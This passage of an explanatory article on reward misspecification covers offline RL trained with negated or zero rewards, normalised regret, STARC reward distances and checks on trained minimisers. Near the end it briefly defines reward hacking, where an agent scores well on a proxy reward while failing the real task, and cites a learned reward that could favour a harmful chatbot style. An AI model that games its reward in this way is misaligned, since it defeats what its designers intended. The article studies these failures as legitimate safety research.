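| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 41.0 | 42.2 | 37.9 | 42.4 |
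| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 94.0 | 93.1 | 93.5 | 89.3 | 94.0 |

On Hopper's medium data, ATAC scored higher with the negated reward than with the true one, and highest (94.0) with no reward. The negated reward penalises the robot for every step it stays upright, yet the robot stayed upright for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the recorded data.

In Hopper's random data, the recorded robots fell after about 22 steps, but the policy ATAC trained with −R stayed up for 959. Its score of 30.5 is close to what a hopper gets for standing still, which is a return of about 1,000, or roughly 31 on this scale.

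The lengths of the recordings explain this. A recording of Hopper or Walker2d stops when the robot falls, so longer recordings have higher scores in most of these datasets. In Hopper's medium data, the score is almost proportional to the length. A learner that tries to stay within the data for as long as possible therefore learns not to fall.

HalfCheetah never terminates early, so all its recordings last 1,000 steps. Staying within the data therefore does not favour the better recordings, and the sign of the reward matters more. On the medium-expert dataset, which combines mediocre and expert behaviour, negating the reward lowered ATAC's score from 91.5 to 41.0, almost exactly the average of the mediocre recordings. The learner did minimise the return, but only to the level of the worse behaviour in the data, whereas running backwards would have scored below zero.

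Expert data leave a policy even less choice, because it can stay within the data only by acting like the expert. ATAC and PSPI reached expert level on all three robots when trained with the negated reward. IQL and CQL did so on Walker2d and HalfCheetah but not on Hopper.

### When the wrong reward does lower the score

Li and colleagues count the medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2d among their negative results. Several different policies generated each dataset, so a learned policy can stay within the data in several ways. On Hopper, PSPI's score dropped from 101.4 with the true reward to 31.0 with −R.

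This is a partial success for someone who wants a minimiser. PSPI's robots stayed upright for all 1,000 steps in every run, and their score again matches that of standing still. This seems to be nearly the lowest return a hopper can get without falling or hopping backwards.

Negating the reward barely changed the decision transformer's score. On Hopper's medium data, it scored 62.4 with the true reward and 62.6 with the negated one. Li and colleagues suggest that similar results on Meta-World may arise because the decision transformer does not explicitly maximise return.

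CQL almost failed on Walker2d with every wrong reward, except on the expert data. The cause of its low scores probably involves how Li and colleagues prepared the data, even though the scores look like successful minimisation.

### The missing falls

For training with a wrong reward, Li and colleagues removed the transitions in which Hopper or Walker2d falls. This removes the main reason to fall under −R, because falling no longer stops the negative rewards by ending the episode. If the dataset includes falls that end the episode, falling stays within the data, and even a pessimistic learner should choose it. Without those transitions, the learner has no evidence about what follows a fall and assumes the worst.

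Li and colleagues made this choice because they wanted to test whether an agent stays safe when its data contain only safe states, and a recorded fall would add an unsafe state where the agent could remain forever. D4RL also stores a placeholder instead of the real next state after a fall, so removing only the termination marker would have left faulty data.

To separate the two changes, they also trained with the true reward after removing the falls. ATAC and PSPI gave similar results either way, but IQL and CQL often did much worse without the falls, as CQL did on Walker2d.

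| Walker2d dataset | R, falls included | R, falls removed | −R, falls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 81.4 | 2.1 | 14.5 |
| medium-replay | 74.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| medium-expert | 109.3 | −0.2 | 28.0 |

Removing the falls ruined CQL's performance even with the correct reward. Li and colleagues suspect that CQL's value estimates become less stable without terminations. CQL's low scores under −R are therefore poor evidence that it found a worst policy.

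None of the runs combined −R with the original falls, so the experiments do not show what happens when someone negates only the rewards in a D4RL file. If the algorithm handles the terminations correctly, the robot will probably learn to fall, which would look much more like ordinary minimisation.

The choice of training settings also favoured high scores. For every algorithm except the decision transformer, Li and colleagues tried up to four combinations of settings per dataset and reward, and kept the one that scored best under the true reward. For −R, this raises the lowest true return found. ATAC is more pessimistic at lower values of its setting β, and the selected β was 1 or less on 14 of the 15 D4RL datasets with −R, compared with 8 with the true reward. An experimenter looking for a return-minimising policy should instead keep the combination with the lowest true return.

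Leaving out data can also be a deliberate safety measure. In another test, Li and colleagues removed every transition with a safety cost from 16 datasets and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest with the true reward. Overall, the two algorithms performed comparably to specialised safe-learning algorithms, but on tasks that involve moving in circles, their safety costs were about 2.4 to 6 times the limit. Such filtering would also prevent a minimiser from finding the most harmful policies.

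### Robot arms that finish the task anyway

For each Meta-World task, Li and colleagues recorded 10 attempts by a hand-written program and 100 by the same program with random noise added to its actions. They rescaled the true reward to lie between −1 and 0, so the negated reward lies between 0 and 1. With the negated reward, an arm that wanders until the 500-step limit generally collects more reward than an arm that finishes the task early.

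ATAC still succeeded most of the time when trained on negated rewards. Its average success rate over the 15 tasks was about 73 per cent with the true reward and 71 per cent with the negated one. Behaviour cloning also averaged about 71 per cent. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 92 per cent of the time with the negated reward and 82 per cent with the true one. IQL was more sensitive to negation, and its success rate on the same task fell from 60 per cent with the true reward to 11 per cent with the negated one.

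These results also depend on how episodes end. Li and colleagues changed the environment so that success ends the episode, while failed attempts run until the time limit. This favours success, because a pessimistic learner assigns zero return to what follows a success and a worse return to what follows a time-out. In the original environment, every recorded episode lasts 500 steps, and Li and colleagues note that data with fixed-length episodes generally lack this advantage.

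### Measuring how favourable the data are

Li and colleagues call a dataset positively biased if policies that stay within it and score well under a wrong reward also do well under R. Their main theorem is that if all such policies come within ε of the highest return, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm with enough data also comes within about ε, whichever wrong reward from the chosen class it trains on.

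If that class includes −R, the theorem guarantees that minimisation will fail, because the policy it finds will have a return within about ε of the maximum. The theorem assumes that the data cover everything the best policy does, and it does not account for how hard it is to find a policy that stays within the data. Li and colleagues prove that ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms can be pessimistic enough, but they do not prove this for IQL or CQL.

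To estimate the bias in practice, they train with all three wrong rewards and compare the worst result with an estimate J* of the highest return:

bias = J* / (J* − min{J_zero, J_random, J_negated}).

If the worst result is at least J*, the estimate is infinite. Setting J* to a score of 100 gives the following values for ATAC.

| Dataset | Worst score with a wrong reward | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|
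| Hopper, expert | 110.7 | infinite |
| Hopper, medium | 91.5 | 11.8 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 48.1 | 1.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 41.0 | 1.7 |

The estimate also depends on the algorithm. On the same Hopper medium data, CQL scored worst with random rewards, at 36.9, which gives a bias of only 1.6.

The bias can also work against the user. Li and colleagues warn that if the data favour bad behaviour, even the correct reward may not produce a good policy, as with the robot data, which contain only walking and jumping. They add that relabelling the rewards may not easily remove social prejudices from a dataset.

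### Later uses and tests

Researchers have since used wrong rewards to check whether a dataset is suitable for testing methods that learn a reward from human preferences. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same zero, random and negated rewards and treats a dataset as unsuitable if training with them leads to high scores. On such a dataset, a bad reward model could look as good as an accurate one.

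*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports two reference scores for IQL on every task, one with the true reward and one with all rewards set to zero. These bound the performance of learned policies on most tasks. The zero-reward score measures how well the agent does without any information about the task, but it is not necessarily the lowest score possible with the data. On Hopper's expert data, for instance, Li and colleagues found that IQL scored 66.7 with zero rewards and 48.5 with negated ones.

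A medical application partly supports the original finding. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) describes PAINT, a method that learns from patients' preferences. To imitate extreme labelling errors, the researchers replaced some labels with the negative of the patient's true preference. Performance deteriorated significantly only when all the labels were negated, whereas on Hopper's medium data even complete negation did no harm. If errors occur at random, the average label has the wrong sign once more than half are negated, so PAINT withstood more than ordinary noise. The researchers suggest that pessimism and the good behaviour of the policy that produced the data may explain this robustness.

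Wrong labels did more damage in a driving task. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) compares three offline algorithms, IQL, CQL and BPPO, under three ways of labelling the rewards, one of which uses labels of 0. The zeros affected IQL and CQL significantly more than BPPO, a method related to PPO. The researchers suggest this is because IQL and CQL calculate each value from later values, so errors from wrong labels can accumulate. They did not test negated rewards, but the result shows that offline training does not always protect a policy from bad labels.

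## Using a trained minimiser to measure regret and test a reward

Regret is the return that a policy loses against the best policy. It depends on the units of the reward, so normalised regret divides it by the return range:

Reg(π) = [max J − J(π)] / [max J − min J].

Normalised regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for a minimiser. For the robot in the hall, J runs from −10 to 5.3, a range of 15.3. Walking to the ledge and jumping has a return of −5.5, so its normalised regret is 10.8/15.3, or 0.71. Choosing every action at random has a return of −1 and a normalised regret of 0.41.

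Dividing by the best return alone gives a less reliable number. The jumping robot's loss of 10.8 is 204 per cent of its best return of 5.3. If the robot received a one-off reward of 100 at the start, every J would rise by 100 and the same loss would be 10 per cent of the best return. In a maze where the best return is −10, the ratio is negative. Dividing by the return range cancels any constant added to every J and any positive factor that multiplies every reward. A constant added to each individual reward may not cancel when episodes differ in length.

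Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, arrives at the same formula for the same reasons and calls it proportional regret. Turner uses the sign identity to define the lowest value, and sets the regret to 0 when all policies tie. The thesis also shows what negation does to the scale. Under −R the best return is −min J and the worst is −max J, so a policy's regret becomes

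[−min J + J(π)] / [−min J + max J] = 1 − Reg(π).

The jumping robot, with 0.71 under R, therefore has 0.29 under −R.

A policy's regrets under R and −R add up to 1, so if a designer can't rule out either reward, every policy has a regret of at least one half under one of them. Turner illustrates this with two states and two candidate reward functions, each rewarding a different state. Alternating between the states gets half the available reward under either candidate, and no policy can guarantee more.

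Worst-case regret can be lower if a supervisor can replace the policy once the right reward is known. Turner proves that if the supervisor does this after t steps, and the agent can always return to its starting state within k more, the regret is at most 1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ, whatever the reward turns out to be. With γ = 0.99 and t = k = 10, this bound is about 0.18. But if the first move is irreversible, the worst-case regret can still be 1.

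### Regret while an agent is learning

Conserva and Rauber (2022), in *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, use the return range to compare learning algorithms across environments. Their software package, Colosseum, contains 80 small benchmark environments. For tasks with episodes of fixed length, they divide the regret of each episode by the difference between the best and worst policies' values. For tasks that never end, they use the average reward per step:

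(ρ* − average reward so far) / (ρ* − ρ⁻),

where ρ* and ρ⁻ are the highest and lowest long-run averages that any policy can reach. The environments have few enough states for the package to calculate such values exactly, so nobody has to train a minimiser.

Each algorithm had up to 500,000 steps per environment. In one group of never-ending tasks, the average normalised regret was 0.17 for UCRL2, an algorithm that assumes the best about actions it knows little about, and 0.85 for a version of Q-learning. These figures count every reward during training, so an agent that finds an excellent policy slowly still scores badly.

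An agent can score near 1 without having learned to do badly. Q-learning scored 0.99 or 1.00 on several versions of MG-Empty, a grid that gives reward only in a few goal states. The lowest return there is close to 0, and an agent gets it by never reaching a goal state.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

STARC, a three-step framework from Skalse and colleagues, estimates how much return a policy loses under the right reward when it is trained on the wrong one. It makes this estimate from the two rewards, without training a policy on either.

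The first is to remove differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential-based shaping. One method, called VAL, fixes some policy, computes its values V under R, and replaces the reward for action a in state s with

E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s),

where the average runs over the possible next states s′. The next steps divide the result by its size and measure the distance to the other reward, treated in the same way.

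In the robot example, if the fixed policy chooses at random, V is −1 in the hall and 1 on the ledge. The size, measured by the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), is 8.58.

| Action | Standardised R | Divided by 8.58 | Same steps for −R |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait in the hall | −0.9 | −0.105 | 0.105 |
| walk to the ledge | 0.9 | 0.105 | −0.105 |
| cross | 6 | 0.699 | −0.699 |
| jump | −6 | −0.699 | 0.699 |

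The last two columns are negatives of each other, and this holds for any reward under which the policies don't all tie. Standardising is linear, so negating R negates the standardised reward without changing its size. Dividing by that size gives a vector u for R and −u for −R. The distance between them is the size of 2u, which is 2, the largest possible distance between two vectors of size 1.

The distance of 2 between R and −R depends on using the same norm to scale the rewards and to measure the distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that the return range is also a valid norm for standardised rewards. Doubling a reward doubles its range, the range of a sum is at most the sum of the ranges, and the range is 0 only if all policies have the same return. Dividing the robot's standardised rewards by their return range of 15.3 and then measuring the L2 distance between R and −R would give 2 ×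 8.58/15.3 = 1.12.

Their main theorems connect the distance d to regret. Suppose R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Switching from π₁ to π₂ then loses at most U × d of the range of returns under R₁, where U is a constant that depends on the environment and the chosen norms. There is also always some such pair of policies for which the switch loses at least L × d of that range, where L is another positive constant. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. The theorems don't give convenient values for U and L, so a distance of 0.1 can't be converted directly into a regret.

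The choice of denominator matters in these theorems. Suppose an agent presses button A or B, and a coin toss then gives a reward of 1,000 for heads or −1,000 for tails. One reward function adds 1 for pressing A, and another subtracts 1 for it. They have opposite best policies, so following the wrong one loses 1 in expected return. That loss is small beside 1,000, but it is the largest difference the agent's choice can make, so the normalised regret is 1. EPIC, an older distance between rewards, would put the two functions close to 0 apart because their values are almost identical. Skalse and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that no constant U exists for EPIC.

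### Testing the distances against regret

To check the theory, Skalse and colleagues generated random MDPs with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. For each MDP, they drew pairs of random rewards, R₁ and R₂. Two random rewards are usually unrelated, and the test also needed similar ones, so they moved from R₁ to R₂ in 16 equal steps. This gave 49,152 comparisons.

For each comparison, the researchers used value iteration to find the best policy for each reward, and the worst by maximising the negated reward. They then ran each policy for 32 episodes, one from every starting state, stopping each episode when the cumulative discount fell below 0.00001, after about 225 steps. "Rollout regret" is the average of two normalised regrets, each measured by evaluating one reward's best policy under the other reward.

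The appendix probably contains a mistake. It describes the second of the two worst policies as the minimiser of R₂, but for the 15 rewards between R₁ and R₂, the formula requires the minimiser of the intermediate reward. If the code also used the minimiser of R₂, it would have set the bottom of the range too high in those cases.

The table gives the correlation between rollout regret and some of the 223 measures compared. DARD is a variant of EPIC that accounts for the transition probabilities. L1 is the sum of absolute values.

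| Standardisation | Size | Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | L2 | L2 | 0.618 |
| EPIC | L2 | L2 | 0.778 |
| DARD | L2 | L2 | 0.782 |
| VAL | L2 | L2 | 0.856 |
| VAL | L1 | L1 | 0.873 |
| VAL | not divided | L2 | 0.146 |

Leaving out the division by size does far more damage than using an older standardisation method. None of these measures used the return range as the size, perhaps because computing it requires finding two more policies for every pair of rewards.

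Skalse and colleagues also estimated distances in Reacher, the simulated arm, where sampling has to replace exact calculation.

| Reward compared with the original | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original plus potential-based shaping | 0 | 0.897 |
| Original plus a less important second target | fairly small | 1.257 |
| Random | about 1.41 | 1.378 |
| Negated original | 2 | 1.706 |

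The estimated distances are in the correct order, but their values are wrong. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimates are too large because the method adds up absolute values, which makes all noise positive. That can't explain why the negated reward came out too close. Independent errors in the two standardised rewards would explain both errors, since they make any two rewards look less related, pulling every distance towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. Estimates made by sampling should therefore include a shaped copy and a negated copy of the reward to show the usable scale, which in Reacher ran from about 0.9 to 1.7 instead of from 0 to 2.

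### What a missed minimum does to regret

In larger environments an experimenter has to train the minimiser, and training may stop at a return above the true minimum. Suppose the best return is 100, the policy under test gets 70, and the true minimum is 0. The policy's normalised regret is (100 − 70)/(100 − 0) = 0.30. If the lowest return found in training is 40, the calculation instead gives (100 − 70)/(100 − 40) = 0.50.

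Missing the true minimum return always makes regret look larger than it is, because the error shrinks only the denominator. Missing the true maximum has the opposite effect, as the next table shows for the same policy.

| | Best return found: 100 | Best return found: 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum found: 0 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Minimum found: 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Within one task, a missed minimum multiplies every policy's regret by the same factor, here 100/60, so the policies keep their order. Comparisons between tasks are less reliable. For example, a policy in another task with a correctly measured regret of 0.40 would look better than this one, although it is worse.

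Sometimes the error shows up as a regret above 1. A policy with a return of 20 would have a regret of 80/60 = 1.33, which is impossible, so the found minimum of 40 must be too high. Code that clips regret to between 0 and 1 would hide this error.

### Comparing two candidate rewards

Minimisers can also help a designer see how much the choice of reward matters. The designer trains a maximiser and a minimiser for each of two candidate rewards and scores all four policies under both rewards.

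This example uses a warehouse robot and two rewards. Reward A gives 1 for each box delivered, and reward B does the same but subtracts 1 for each collision. The figures below are invented, and all shifts are the same length.

| Policy | Behaviour | J under A | J under B | Regret under A | Regret under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser of A | 100 boxes, 40 collisions | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.06 |
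| Maximiser of B | 90 boxes, 5 collisions | 90 | 85 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Minimiser of A | stands still | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Minimiser of B | rams the shelves 300 times | 0 | −300 | 1 | 1 |

Both maximisers do well under both rewards, but the regret of 0.06 is small partly because ramming the shelves scores so badly. The choice between A and B may therefore matter more than that figure suggests, even if the robot will be trained to do well. If a bumper limited the robot to 40 collisions per shift, the lowest return under B would be −40 and the same policy's regret would be 25/125 = 0.20, even though neither maximiser had changed. The possibility of a disaster makes ordinary mistakes look minor on this scale, which is a good reason to report the raw returns as well.

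The minimisers behave differently, and standing still is the worst result under A but far from the worst under B. This difference is partly luck, because A gives 0 to every robot that delivers nothing, so those robots tie. Another training run on −A might have produced a robot that rams the shelves, and then the two rewards would have appeared to have the same worst behaviour. Several runs per reward will usually show whether there are such ties.

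Two rewards can agree on the best and worst outcomes but disagree about those in between. If three outcomes are worth 10, 9 and 0 under one reward and 10, 1 and 0 under another, the middle outcome has a regret of 0.1 under the first and 0.9 under the second. Scoring some half-trained policies as well would reveal this difference.

If each reward's maximiser has a regret near 1 under the other reward, the designer should look for a sign error. By Turner's result, every policy's two regrets add up to 1 when one reward is the negative of the other, so the designer can also check whether the regrets of half-trained policies add up to 1.

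Early termination can make two very different rewards look alike. Suppose a version of Hopper can reach only 0.5 m/s in either direction. One reward is for forward speed and the other for backward speed, and both include the survival bonus of 1 per step. Both minimisers fall at once and get a return of about 20 under either reward. The forward maximiser gets 1,500 under its own reward but 500 under the other, a regret of 1,000/1,480, or 0.68. The minimisers agree only because both rewards include a bonus for staying up. The designer can spot this from the episode lengths, then repeat all four runs with a fixed number of steps to compare how the robots move.

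Comparing rewards on recorded data instead of on trained policies can miss serious faults. Lukas, who co-wrote a 2025 ICML paper on reward learning, describes learned rewards that have a low average error on their training data but whose best policy has high regret. If a bad policy's behaviour makes up less than a share ε of the data, a learned reward can make that policy optimal with an average error of at most ε. One example is a chatbot that gives harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space, a style that hardly appears in any training set.

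The paper proves that regret stays below L if the average error, as a share of the reward's own range, is less than

(1 − γ)/√2 × (return range / reward range) × (share of the rarest state-action pair in the data) × L.

Suppose the return range is as large as possible, so (1 − γ) times the ratio of the two ranges equals 1. If the rarest pair makes up a millionth of the data and L is 0.1, the error must be below about 0.00000007. With a narrower return range, the error must be even smaller. Lukas stresses that this is a worst-case analysis and that deep learning often does better in practice.

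### When an adversary chooses the reward

"Worst case" has another meaning in recent work on reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a stand-in reward, or proxy, while doing badly at the real task. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy against an adversary that chooses the reward. The adversary may pick any reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy on the states and actions a reference policy visits. The problem is

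max over π of min over R of J(π, R),

whereas a minimiser solves min over π of J(π, R) for one fixed R.

In the warehouse, if an adversary could choose only between rewards A and B, the four policies' worst-case returns would be 60, 85, 0 and −300. The max–min choice is therefore the maximiser of B, a careful and useful robot, while the minimiser of B rams the shelves. The worst-case returns that Liu and colleagues report are low because the reward is unfavourable, so they can't serve as the bottom of a return range.

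Their limit on the adversary also avoids Turner's lower bound of one half. Negating a reward reverses its correlation with the proxy, so if r is positive, the adversary can never choose from both a reward and its negative. The limit doesn't constrain the reward where the reference policy never goes, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily low there.

### A random policy as the zero point

Many benchmarks avoid searching for a minimum by scoring a random policy 0 and an expert 1 or 100. A random policy needs no training, and two laboratories that define it the same way will get the same result apart from sampling noise.

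The drawback of using random play as the zero point is that its return can fall anywhere in the return range. For example, random play opens the 20-digit lock about once in a million episodes. If opening the lock gives 1, random play is almost the worst policy, and either zero point gives nearly the same scores. If opening it gives −1, random play is almost the best policy, with a return of about −0.000001. A policy that opens the lock once in 100 episodes then falls short of the best policy by only 1 per cent of the return range, but this is more than 10,000 times the gap between the best policy and random play.

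The return from random play also depends on details that don't affect what the agent can achieve. If the robot on the ledge had two identical buttons for jumping, it would jump two times in three when choosing at random, and its average return from the ledge would be −1 instead of 1. The best and worst returns would stay the same.

A random baseline is usually enough for ranking good policies on one task, and it is safer than a badly trained minimiser. The return range is necessary when policies may do worse than random, or when regret has to mean the same thing for different rewards. In these cases, the random policy's return is worth reporting too, so that readers can see where it falls in the range.

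### Checking a found minimum

The simplest check is to compare the trained minimiser's return under R with that of every other available policy: random play, an untrained network, early versions of the maximiser, and hand-written policies that stand still, fall over or push as hard as possible. If any of them has a lower return, training did not find the minimum, and the experimenter can use that lower return instead.

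Training with several random seeds and at least two kinds of algorithm makes missing the lowest-return policy less likely. The experimenter should keep the lowest result instead of the average, but then measure that policy again on new episodes. If 20 policies all have a true return of 40 and each measurement has a standard error of 5, the lowest of the 20 measurements will be about 31 on average, purely by chance. Even runs that agree closely may all have missed the minimum, because they may have settled on the same easily learned policy, such as a robot falling over.

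A trained minimiser can be checked on a small version of the task, which can be solved exactly. Conserva and Rauber's package lets the user change the size of each environment, so one can solve a small grid by value iteration on −R and then train the minimiser on the same grid. A gap between the two returns suggests a mistake in the code or the settings. If they match, the reward signs and episode endings are probably right, though training may still fail to find the minimum on a larger grid.

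If the task never ends, the lowest possible reward, r_min, gives a lower bound of r_min/(1 − γ) on the discounted return. The same bound holds with early termination if r_min is zero or negative. If r_min is positive, early termination lowers the bound to r_min, because the agent may be able to stop after one step.

The floor is often far below the true minimum. For the robot in the hall, the floor is −5/(1 − 0.9) = −50, but the true minimum is −10 because the robot can fall into the pit only once. The floor still limits the error. In the example with a best return of 100, suppose that γ = 0.98 and no reward is below −1. The floor is then −50, so the true minimum lies between −50 and the found minimum of 40. The policy with a return of 70 therefore has a normalised regret between 30/150 and 30/60, and an experimenter who can't improve the search can report a range of 0.20 to 0.50.
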